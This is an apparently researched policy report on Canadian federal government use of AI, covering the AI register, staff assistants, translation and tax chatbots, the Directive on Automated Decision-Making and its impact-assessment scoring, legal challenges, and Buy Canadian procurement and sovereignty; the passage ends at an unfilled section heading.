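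Pichette's private-sector background may matter less than Lewis fears or Carney hopes. Carney has put business executives in charge of several new agencies. One of these executives, Doug Guzman of the Defence Investment Agency, is reportedly about to step down out of frustration with the bureaucracy. Pichette will also depend on cooperation from deputy ministers, who still own most of the systems that need replacing.

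## What do federal departments already use AI for?

Departments were using AI long before the government created a fund for new technology. In November 2025 the Treasury Board Secretariat published the first government-wide register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. Most of the systems help public servants draft text, translate it, search documents or pick out files that need attention, while far fewer deal directly with the public.

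### What does the federal AI register show?

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis and covers every entry. It found that departments were still developing 44 per cent of the systems, or about 180, while 39 per cent, or about 160, were in regular operation. Public servants were the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems, but these systems can also affect other people. For example, a tool that only border officers use can affect any traveller.

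A few organisations, including Statistics Canada, the National Research Council and Employment and Social Development Canada, account for most of the entries. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most do not appear. Some may not use AI, and others may not have reported using it.

The Government of Canada (2025) describes the register as an early version for gathering feedback. Officials assembled it from documents they already had, such as impact assessments and answers to questions in Parliament. Departments could choose whether to include pilots, and some entries are incomplete. A department with many entries may simply have kept better records. Several departments have adopted or adapted the same chatbot, CANChat, so the register probably has more entries than distinct tools.

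An entry in Canada's AI register typically gives a system's purpose, stage, data sources and developer. Das and colleagues found much less about how staff learn to check the results or what they do when the software is wrong. While the register was being developed, the law scholar Teresa Scassa recommended in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that it link to each system's published impact assessment and note where in the process a person oversees the system.

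A second version was still in draft in June 2026 and is due by the end of the year, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The counts above are therefore a year old, and some systems have spread quickly since then.

### General assistants for staff

CANChat is a chatbot that Shared Services Canada developed for public servants. An employee types a request or pastes in text, and a language model returns a draft, a summary, a list of ideas or a spreadsheet formula. Someone preparing for a meeting might ask it to condense a 20-page report into one page of main points. The employee then has to check the summary for important omissions and false statements. Shared Services Canada's *CANChat* warns that the tool predicts text from patterns, makes mistakes and needs review. Staff may not use it for sensitive or classified material.

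About 5,300 employees, roughly 1.5 per cent of the public service, were using CANChat in a pilot in June 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Tells Federal Workers* (2025). The number is probably much higher now, because Shared Services Canada later reported that more than 20 departments were using the tool. It planned to extend CANChat to the whole government in stages, starting in July 2026.

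The Logic reports that many public servants also have Microsoft Copilot, which does similar work inside programs such as Word and Outlook. It can use their emails and documents, so employees don't have to paste everything into a separate chat. But the number of people with access is a poor guide to how much they use either assistant, because it counts people who rarely use one the same as people who use it every day.

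An assistant like this is also hard to rate with a single accuracy score, because a draft with one wrong date may still save an hour if the employee notices the mistake but could do real damage if nobody does.

Some departments are trying assistants for narrower jobs. Das and colleagues describe pilots of commercial legal research tools in which staff compare the AI's results with those of their usual methods. National Defence, Public Services and Procurement Canada and Transport Canada have explored software that helps black out protected passages in documents before public release. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), specialists still review every file.

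### Translation

Federal employees can use GCtranslate to translate text quickly between English and French, the government's two working languages, without sending it to the professional translators at the Translation Bureau. They paste in up to 50,000 characters or upload a document. The bureau helped build the tool and trained the model on its own large collection of bilingual government texts, so GCtranslate should handle federal terms better than a general translation website.

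The employee must then decide how much checking the translation needs. An informal email may need only a quick read. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires a professional translator to review anything public or intended for a minister.

In the first pilot, which began in June 2025, about 800 people a day used the tool to translate a combined million words a day, around three pages each. By 30 June 2026 it was available in 69 organisations and had translated about 380 million words, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Human translators handled about 253 million words in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. The wider roll-out began in April 2026 and is due to continue until March 2027.

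In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director at Public Services and Procurement Canada, explains that employees use the tool for everyday text they never sent to the bureau. Many had been pasting such text into insecure public websites because they didn't want to wait days for a translation. The tool's larger total therefore doesn't mean it has taken over 380 million words of the translators' work.

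The direction of the translations supports Toh's account. About 30 per cent of GCtranslate's work is from French into English, compared with about 7 per cent of the translators' work for departments. Translators mostly turn finished English documents into French. GCtranslate's more even split suggests that many people use it to read or write ordinary messages.

There is less evidence on quality. Public Services and Procurement Canada's presentation *GCtranslate* reports user satisfaction above 90 per cent in the first pilot, but an employee who reads little French would struggle to notice mistakes in a French translation. The presentation gives an example of an error in which "bin" was translated as *poubelle*, a garbage can, which would be wrong in a document about storage bins.

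Besides GCtranslate, federal translation software includes JUSTranslate, which the Department of Justice has had since October 2023, partly because its staff can't put confidential legal documents into public websites. In 2017, the bureau gave its professional translators neural machine translation, an AI method that learns from earlier translations. *A Longitudinal Study of the Adoption of Specialized MT Systems* (2026) examines the use of similar software over two and a half years at Parliament, where translators can choose whether to use it. Some of the words in the total for human translators may therefore have started as machine translations.

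### The tax agency's chatbot and its human agents

Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, answers general questions about taxes and benefits on the agency's website. It can't see a person's tax account, and no employee checks its answers before visitors see them. According to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), people asked Charlie more than 18 million questions in its first six years or so, or about 3 million a year. The agency's human agents answered just over 10 million calls in 2024-25.

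For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, and other public AI tools answered five correctly.

Auditor General Karen Hogan later told members of Parliament that the agency had given Charlie only general information about personal income tax, which helps explain why Charlie failed on business questions.

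The test was also very small, with only six questions, so one more correct answer would have raised Charlie's score by 17 percentage points. The agency had at one stage measured Charlie's accuracy at 70 per cent, which is itself poor. A chatbot with that accuracy would still get two or fewer of six randomly chosen questions right about 7 per cent of the time. The audit is good evidence that Charlie had serious gaps, but six questions are too few to estimate what share of all its answers were wrong.

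To assess the human agents, the auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general questions. They also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls, some about the caller's own account.

| Topic | Auditors' calls: general questions answered accurately | Recorded calls: general questions answered accurately | Recorded calls: account questions answered accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
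| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The two sets of results for general questions differ widely, possibly because the auditors asked harder questions than most callers do. The recordings also included few general questions, perhaps ten on each topic, so those percentages are rough. Either way, the agents were much better at individual tax questions when they could look at the caller's account.

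This makes it hard to say whether the chatbot or the agents did better. Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, which is better than the agents' 17 per cent on individual taxes but worse than their results on the other topics. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general enquiries. Even if Charlie always answered correctly, it could not handle the rest without access to people's accounts.

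In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency replaced its chatbot, Charlie, with a version that uses generative AI, which writes new answers instead of choosing from prepared ones. According to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) briefing, the new chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. It was about 90 per cent accurate in the agency's tests before release.

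That would be a large improvement, but the evidence comes from the agency's own testing, not a repeat of the audit. The agency had also reported accuracy and call quality above 87 per cent for its human agents, far better than the auditors found when they phoned. A new outside test with several hundred questions across all three topics would be much more convincing.

### AI Answers

Another chatbot, AI Answers, covers the whole federal government. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), the team behind the government's main website, began testing it in summer 2025. One person asked why their old-age pension still came by cheque when they already had direct deposit for tax refunds. The chatbot explained that the two programmes don't automatically share direct deposit details, and linked to the sign-up page.

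The software first checks the question for names, phone numbers and other personal details. If it finds any, it asks the person to remove them instead of sending the question to the AI model. Otherwise it searches federal websites, downloads the relevant pages, and writes an answer of about four sentences with one link. If the question is in French or another language, it translates the question into English before writing the answer, then translates the answer back. It allows three questions in a conversation, because long conversations tend to drift off the subject.

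The person using the service then has to check the link and act on the answer. Experts from the web team and other departments evaluate a sample of the answers but don't approve each one in advance.

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy in the evaluated sample | Positive user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| June-July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October-November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025-January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

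These results are much stronger than the old Charlie's, and they come from real visitors' questions. But positive feedback fell as accuracy rose. The third trial covered more complex topics, which may explain part of the drop, but feedback had already fallen by 11 percentage points in the second. An accurate answer can also fail to solve someone's problem. Evaluators' most common complaint in that trial was that a link led to a general page instead of the specific one the person needed. In the second trial, experts rated 95 per cent of answers accurate but only 80.5 per cent both fully correct and useful.

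Visitors to the government's websites leave about 3,000 comments a day. If AI Answers handled that many questions at 96.7 per cent accuracy, it would give about 100 wrong answers a day. Some would do no harm, but a wrong filing date could cost someone money.

Gil Côté, the product manager, says in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026) that ChatGPT scored about 56 per cent on a standard set of questions about federal services, and he uses this to explain why the government built its own tool. However, the auditors found that public AI tools answered five of six tax questions correctly. The two tests used different questions, and public tools change quickly, so neither result shows how today's ChatGPT would compare with AI Answers. AI Answers was using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, so its better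 score is probably due largely to the federal web pages and instructions the team supplied. The team can also switch to a newer model.

The office planned a wider launch in 2026-27. In the trials, the share of visitors who tried the service ranged from less than 0.1 per cent on some health pages to 2 per cent on the government's contact page.

### Sorting applications, claims and tax files

Some systems help officers decide which files to look at first, or what to look for in them. Employment and Social Development Canada uses one for Employment Insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs. New information about a claimant's past work, such as a correction from an employer, can require recalculating the benefit, though the amount often stays the same. The software predicts which cases would not change, so that officers can concentrate on the others.

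If the software wrongly sets a case aside and no officer reviews it, the claimant may keep receiving the wrong amount without knowing. Das and colleagues found that the register gives little insight into how officers make up for the limits of such systems.

The Canada Border Services Agency uses a model to give low-value courier packages a risk score, which can help officers choose what to inspect. Another tool searches for names across many records and flags travellers and goods that may be high-risk. Its "fuzzy" search can find a name even when the spelling differs slightly, which helps with names copied from another alphabet but can also match two different people. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

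Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses AI to match data, prepare bulk emails and speed up routine, low-risk applications for work permits, passports and temporary residence. Employment and Social Development Canada uses AI to highlight key details for officers who assess employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. The officers still make the decisions, but they may pay less attention to anything the software didn't highlight.

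The Canada Revenue Agency has a system that looks for fraudulent transactions. It compares activity with billions of past records and with logs of who used the agency's systems. An unusual pattern can be a sign of fraud, but it can also come from an honest person who has just moved and changed banks, so someone needs to investigate before the agency acts.

A high accuracy rate can be misleading for this kind of work because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of every million transactions are fraudulent, and the software catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would catch 99 frauds and flag almost 10,000 honest transactions. About 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms, even though the software classified 99 per cent of transactions correctly. The public therefore needs to know how often each kind of mistake happens, but Das and colleagues found that many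 entries in the register don't mention errors or limits.

The number of employees who use a sorting tool is also a poor measure of its importance, because a few dozen officers could use a system that affects hundreds of thousands of claims. The number of files the system processes would be a more useful measure.

### Do any departments use AI agents?

An assistant such as CANChat writes something, for example a summary of a claimant's letter, and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. An AI agent can use other software to carry out several steps towards a goal. It could read the letter, open the claim, compare it with the employer's records, write to the claimant for a missing form and update the file when the form arrives.

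This could save much more time, but it creates more opportunities for mistakes. If an agent did each of ten steps correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete the job without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. A person could check the work after every step, but that would use up some of the time saved.

The term "agent" can be confusing because the developers of AI Answers also use it for the system's parts. Each does a small piece of the work of answering a question. None of them changes a claim or submits an application, so for the public AI Answers is still a chatbot.

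In July 2026, Shared Services Canada's *GC AI Platform* listed "agentic workflow AI tools" among the applications on a shared platform that some departments had started to use. The listing does not name a department that uses an agent or a task that an agent does, so it is weak evidence that anyone used agents in regular work in 2026. Shared Services Canada also uses AI to automate common requests for computer support, according to its *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)* (2026) briefing. An agent could do that work, but so could a simpler program that follows fixed steps to handle requests such as password resets.

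## What rules apply when a department uses AI?

A department's duties depend mostly on what it uses the software for. The strictest rules are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 for tools that make decisions about people or businesses, or help officials make them. The directive can therefore apply to a simple scoring formula but not to a much more powerful chatbot used for something else.

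The directive is an instruction to departments and has less legal force than an Act of Parliament. The Treasury Board Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer helps departments interpret it and oversees their compliance. The secretariat last amended the directive in June 2025.

### Which systems does the directive cover?

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions a system must meet for the directive to apply. A federal department must be using the system. The department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or significantly changed it since. The system must contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must replace or assist human judgment. It must also be in real use, which includes pilots whose results affect actual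 clients.

The software doesn't have to make the final decision. Giving an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation is enough. The guide's examples show how fine the distinctions can be:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the software worked out | Sorting applications by age or province, using rules set in law |
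| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer | A chatbot that directs people to government websites |
| Choosing which job applicants get an interview | Checking that an applicant has filled in every required field |

The directive can therefore apply to some uses of a general assistant and not others. It does not apply when an employee asks Microsoft Copilot to summarise a news article, but it probably does when the employee asks for a summary of a claimant's file before deciding the claim. The department may never have assessed Copilot for that second use and may not know about it.

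Software can also refuse applications without coming under the directive if it only applies a clear legal threshold, because it then doesn't replace anyone's judgment. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Privacy impact reports 2026 to 2027* describes a system for student loan borrowers who need repayment help. It will approve or refuse many applications within seconds and send harder cases to staff. The system is exempt if it only applies limits fixed by regulation, even though the directive covers a tool that only summarises an application for an officer. The exemption is reasonable when the data are right, but a borrower whose file shows the wrong income could be wrongly refused just as quickly.

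The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under the Act that created it, so its system for finding fraudulent transactions doesn't have to comply, even though the guide's list of covered work includes estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, but National Defence is not. National security systems are exempt, though the guide encourages departments to meet every requirement that wouldn't harm security. A department can also ask a government-wide technology review board for an exception.

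### How does the impact assessment work?

The team responsible for a covered system fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of design and again before launch. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

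The risk questions carry up to 169 points. More than 60 per cent of those come from two areas. Questions about data (55 points) cover matters such as whether the system uses personal information and how sensitive it is. Questions about impact (52 points) cover people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The rest concern the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The team's total, as a percentage of 169, sets the level:

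- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

The questions about reducing risk are worth another 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, privacy and fair procedures. A team that earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more) gets 15 per cent off its risk score, and a team that earns fewer gets no deduction.

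If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is hard to defend, because a team that knows little about a supplier's model could report less risk than a team that investigated the same model and found problems. Outside reviewers are supposed to check the answers, but Level I systems don't need a review, so an assessment that wrongly comes out at Level I doesn't get the check most likely to catch the mistake.

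### What must a department do at each level?

The table lists the main duties that increase with the level, taken from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
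| Explanation | General, published online | Individual, for anyone refused | Individual, for anyone refused | Individual, for anyone refused |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

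At every level, the department must get legal advice, test the data and the model for bias, monitor the results, publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision.

Before the June 2025 amendments, the secretariat consulted on a draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft kept the main rules on peer review and final decisions, but proposed extending notice and staff training to Level I. It also proposed that departments record complaints and staff overrides of the system, and that before launching a system they send the secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive. The final text doesn't follow the draft's numbering exactly, so other details may have changed. However, the current assessment tool refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 directive had one, which suggests that the final text kept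 the summary requirement.

The rule on final decisions affects how much labour a system can save. At Levels I and II, the department could let the software decide alone. At Levels III and IV, software can shorten an officer's work on a file, but the officer still has to decide every case.

Peer review is the main outside check before launch, and it usually takes one to three months, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and come from outside the department. But the department picks the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. Instead of the full review, the department can also publish a summary that it helped write.

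### An invented example: ranking benefit applications

Suppose a department receives 60,000 applications a year for a disability benefit and wants software to rank them by how much checking they need. Everything in this example is invented except the scoring rules.

In plan A, the software ranks applications by looking for contradictions on the form. Officers still check every application within two weeks, so the ranking only changes the order, and a mistake delays someone's application by a few days. In plan B, a machine-learning model also uses tax records and medical notes to rank applications. Officers quickly approve the applications at the bottom of the list and hold those at the top for a specialist, a wait that can last four months.

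| Risk area | Maximum | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 10 | 26 |
| Data | 55 | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 169 | 42 (25%) | 95 (56%) |

Plan A is at Level I and plan B at Level III, even though both rank the same applications for the same benefit. Most of the difference comes from the medical and tax data and from the longer wait.

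Plan B could still qualify for Level II. If its team earned 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the deduction would lower the plan's score from 95 to about 81, or 48 per cent. At that level, the head of the department would no longer have to approve the system, and a person would no longer have to make every final decision. With 61 points, plan B would stay at Level III. The deduction gives teams a good reason to consult people and protect their data, but a single point seems a poor basis for dropping the requirement that a person make every final decision.

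At Level II, the department would consult its lawyers and privacy officials early, test the model for bias and examine how it might affect groups such as women, older people and people with particular disabilities. At least one expert would review the system. The department could launch the tool after repeating the assessment and publishing the results in English and French. It would post a notice wherever people apply. If the department later added bank records to the model, it would have to update the assessment.

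Anyone refused the benefit would get an explanation of the main factors in the decision and how to challenge it. An applicant whose file waited four months for a specialist's review might get no explanation, because the duty to explain applies to refusals and regulatory actions, not delays. This is a serious weakness for a ranking tool, since most of the harm it can do comes from delays.

### What applies to chatbots and other AI?

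Most office use of generative AI does not require an impact assessment. The Treasury Board Secretariat has a separate guide on generative AI, first published in 2023. Under the guide, staff should keep personal and protected information out of public tools, check what the software produces and be open about using it. The guide is advice, but departments must still follow the general rules on security, privacy and government records.

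The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* adds a commitment to tell clients and public servants when and how the government uses AI. It also aims to speed up adoption. In a June 2026 note, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said its actions included removing "policy and legislative barriers" and making departments "think AI" in every plan and funding request. These aims can conflict, because a team trying to launch a tool could easily see a three-month peer review that protects applicants as a barrier.

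The Privacy Act is law, and it also covers the Canada Revenue Agency. A department may collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the department's programmes. Treasury Board policy also requires the department to be able to show that it needs the information, and to notify the privacy commissioner about planned systems that could affect Canadians' privacy. People can complain to the commissioner, who can investigate a department and recommend changes but can't order them. The Act dates from 1983 and has no rules specifically about automated decisions.

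The main privacy reform of 2026 concerns companies. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) adds that the bill would create rights concerning automated decisions, with fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The law professor Michael Geist expects it to take effect around 2030. The bill would replace only the private-sector law, so bank customers could gain rights that benefit claimants lack when a decision is automated.

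Canada has no general AI statute. The government's last attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The bill exempted federal institutions, so it would not have governed departments' own systems. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, says AI is in a "legal grey area" on privacy and copyright.

### Do departments follow the rules?

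It is hard to tell whether departments publish every required assessment. They had published 22 by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. The AI register listed about 160 systems in regular operation in November 2025, but most of those help with office work and probably need no assessment.

A fairer comparison counts only systems that handle personal information, since a tool that helps decide someone's claim will normally need it. Das and colleagues found that 21.4 per cent of the entries, or about 88, involved such information. Some of these are still in development, and others belong to exempt agencies or play no part in decisions. Departments have also published more assessments since 2024. But a further 24.4 per cent of entries, or about 100, don't specify their data. The number of missing assessments could be anywhere from a handful to several dozen.

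A register that marked each system as assessed, exempt or overdue would settle most of this. Scassa wanted the register to link to the assessments, and noted that departments are meant to publish them and that some are published.

The immigration department comes closer to this. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the department's tools and whether each has an assessment. The tool that assigns visitor visa applications from overseas has one, and uses advanced analytics as well as officers' own rules. A tool for applications from inside Canada uses only officers' rules, and its assessment is marked "not required". That is a little surprising, since under the scope guide, rules based on officers' experience and judgment can bring a system under the directive. The tool may be exempt because it is older than the directive or does purely clerical sorting,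 but the list doesn't give a reason.

The department also continues to publish new assessments. In November 2025, it published one on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* for a tool that helps officers decide whether students qualify to extend their study permits.

Two published assessments of Employment Insurance tools show that a higher score doesn't always mean a higher impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool that predicts which recalculations won't change a benefit put it at Level I, with 30 points. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool meant to reduce a backlog put it at Level II, with 27 points. This is probably because the secretariat has changed the questionnaire over the years. In an earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximum was 126 points, so 30 was about 24 per cent.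 A score of 27 could have reached Level II only in a version with a lower maximum.

Level I seems too low for the recalculation tool, because its mistakes can leave claimants with the wrong amount. Under the 2023 rules, the department didn't have to tell claimants about the tool or have an outside expert review it. The current questionnaire has more questions about the data and the algorithm, so a new assessment might result in a different level.

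### Can people challenge a decision in court?

Someone refused a visa or permit can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The court checks whether the officer followed a fair process and reached a reasonable result. If the applicant wins, the court usually sends the application to another officer for a new decision instead of deciding it itself.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that helps officers view and process applications. The department maintains that Chinook doesn't use AI. Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had helped assemble material, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The test was whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used.

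This approach works fairly well when a refusal letter contains an obvious mistake, but much less well when a flaw in the software shows up only across many cases. For example, a model might flag applicants from one country for extra checks twice as often as it should. Officers could still give a reasonable explanation for each refusal, and no single applicant would have the data to show the pattern.

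A ranking tool is even harder to challenge, because a low place in a queue isn't a refusal. An applicant can ask the court to order a decision after an unreasonable delay, but going to court to find out why a file hasn't moved is expensive.

### Are the rules enforceable?

Unions argue that the government is adopting AI before it has made proper rules. *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), by the National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE), criticizes the national strategy for mentioning several planned laws without dates or details. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) asked the Senate for laws that would restrict the use of AI in hiring and dismissal and require employers to negotiate over new AI systems. CUPE's *Budget 2025* also accuses the government of taking "the low road in its own operations".

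These two unions mostly represent workers outside the federal public service. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), which represents many federal employees, has made the most direct complaints. It reported in June 2026 that managers had turned down requests for AI training and that some had encouraged staff to use unvetted tools, even with sensitive data. PSAC doesn't say how many cases there were, so they may be isolated. But they involve everyday use of AI assistants, which the directive mostly doesn't cover.

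Federal employees have one right that can be enforced through an outside process. PSAC points to Article 24 of its agreements, which requires 180 days' written notice and consultation before technological changes that affect members' jobs. The union can file a grievance if a department ignores this, although the two sides might disagree about whether a new chatbot is that kind of change. PSAC now wants to ban automated systems entirely from hiring and discipline decisions. Under the directive, departments can use software to screen job applicants if they meet its requirements.

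Das and colleagues argue that the public can see AI systems but can't contest them, a problem they call "visibility without contestability". A claimant who reads about a tool in the register doesn't learn whether it affected their file or how to object.

The government says it already has suitable rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat note, which contains a suggested reply for its minister, Shafqat Ali, says that the AI strategy and "various policy tools" ensure responsible use and that the register provides transparency. The critics sometimes understate these rules, which are quite demanding at Levels III and IV. The 2023 directive also allowed the Treasury Board to respond to violations with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act.

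Still, the government supervises itself. The 2024 draft removed the section on consequences and assigned the secretariat to monitor departments and recommend improvements. The Treasury Board would keep its general powers over departments, but no independent body would hear a complaint that a department had skipped an assessment or scored it too low.

The problem would get worse if oversight of the directive moved to Digital Transformation Canada, which promotes AI across departments and supplies many of their tools.

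## Which companies' AI will the government buy?

The rules on automated decisions are the same for Canadian and foreign software. The government's preference for Canadian suppliers comes from separate policies, whose definitions of a Canadian supplier differ.

In its national strategy, AI for All, the federal government promises to be a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies. An anchor customer is a large, dependable buyer whose orders give a young company income and should make it easier to win other customers, such as foreign banks or hospitals. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets no target for how much AI departments should buy from Canadian companies. Under its "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada builds key capabilities at home when it can, but works with allies or buys existing products when that makes more sense, so departments can keep buying from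 American companies.

Budget 2025 promised a "made-in-Canada" AI tool for the whole government. According to The Logic, Shared Services Canada was to lead the work with help from National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment. The "made-in-Canada" label is loose and could cover AI Answers, which a federal team built around an OpenAI model.

### How does the Buy Canadian Policy work?

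The strategy relies on the Buy Canadian Policy, which took effect on 16 December 2025, to steer contracts to Canadian companies. Under the Government of Canada's *Contracting Policy Notice 2025-7* (2025), officials discount a Canadian supplier's price when they compare bids and give extra points for Canadian content. The discount is 10 per cent and the content incentive can reach 25 per cent, according to the law firm Fasken's *Small Business Procurement Program Launches as Buy Canadian Reforms Expand* (2026). The policy first applied to purchases of $25 million or more, but the government has since lowered the threshold to $5 million and expects the policy to cover five times as many purchases as a result.

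Suppose a foreign company offers an AI system for $10 million and a Canadian company offers an equally good one for $10.8 million. Officials would treat the Canadian bid as $9.72 million, so it would win on price, and the government would pay $800,000 more than it had to. With the discount alone, a Canadian company could charge up to about 11 per cent more and still win.

However, the foreign company may get the same discount. In *Buy Canadian policy lets foreign-owned firms qualify as Canadian, Lightbound says* (Osman, 2025), procurement minister Joël Lightbound says a supplier only has to "actively operate" in Canada, with a physical workplace and Canadian tax filings. It doesn't need a Canadian head office or Canadian-controlled intellectual property. Blakes' *Federal Government Rolls Out Its Buy Canadian Policy* (2026) adds that there is no minimum number of employees, though a supplier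 can't send nearly all the valuable work abroad. Microsoft and Amazon can meet these conditions through their Canadian operations. In the example, both bids would get the discount and the cheaper one would win, unless the Canadian company earned enough extra points for content.

The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, wants the preference to go to domestically owned firms. Its policy director, Laurent Carbonneau, warned that wealth and intellectual property would otherwise "continue to leak out of Canada". A rule about where people work can protect jobs in Canada but can't stop profits from leaving. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives is more positive about the definition because it is meant to exclude middlemen who pass the work to people abroad.

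The policy has other limits. The responsible minister can approve an exception if buying Canadian would cost unreasonably more or go against the public interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Buy Canadian* (2025). A department could cite the public interest to buy a much better foreign model. Many AI pilots also cost less than $5 million. A separate programme covers purchases between $10,000 and $5 million. It requires officials to design these purchases with small businesses in mind, but Fasken notes that the government hasn't explained how it will check that they do.

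Since December 2025, the independent trade tribunal has not been able to examine measures that favour Canadian suppliers or content, so a losing bidder has few ways to challenge the preference itself.

### What makes an AI system sovereign?

For a long time the government used the word "sovereign" without defining it. BetaKit's *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* argues that the government applied the label to data centres, cloud partnerships and promises about data storage without a consistent standard. Osborne made a similar complaint about the computing commitment in Budget 2026.

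Two weeks later, the government published a definition of a sovereign provider for its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing. The provider must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", run its computers in Canada, and process and store data there (Geist, 2026, *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*).

Microsoft would fail the ownership condition, even though it can count as a Canadian supplier under the Buy Canadian Policy. The stricter definition applies to a subsidy for companies, so it doesn't bind a department choosing its own software.

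People who call an AI system sovereign may be referring to who owns the company, where it developed the model, where the data are stored, or which country's courts can demand the data. These criteria can conflict. For example, a department could use a model from the Toronto company Cohere in a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that the American company CoreWeave runs. Or it could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant entirely within a Canadian data centre that Microsoft runs.

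| Question | Cohere model, CoreWeave data centre | Microsoft Copilot, Canadian data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the AI company? | Canadian and foreign investors | Mainly American and other foreign investors |
| Where did the model come from? | A Canadian company | American companies |
| Where are the data? | Canada | Canada |
| Whose courts could demand the data? | Canada's, and possibly those of the United States | Canada's and those of the United States |
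| What if the American company cut off service? | The department could move the model to other computers | The department would lose the assistant |

Both systems keep the data in Canada, and in both an American company holds or processes it. The clearest advantage of the Cohere system, shown in the last row, is that the department could replace CoreWeave, which supplies the computers, if its contract with Cohere allowed that. Copilot is Microsoft's own service, so the department can't move it to another provider.

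A third arrangement, in which the department runs a model on its own computers, could do better than either of these because no outside company would need to handle the data. The department could use a Cohere model or a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download. An American open-weight model would fail a test based on ownership or origin but could give the department more control than a Canadian model on a rented American cloud.

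The consultancy Deloitte argues for defining sovereignty by control and legal jurisdiction, and for treating support for Canadian companies as a separate goal. That seems right, because a department may have a good reason to pay extra for either, but it needs to know which one it is paying for.

### Can the United States obtain data stored in Canada?

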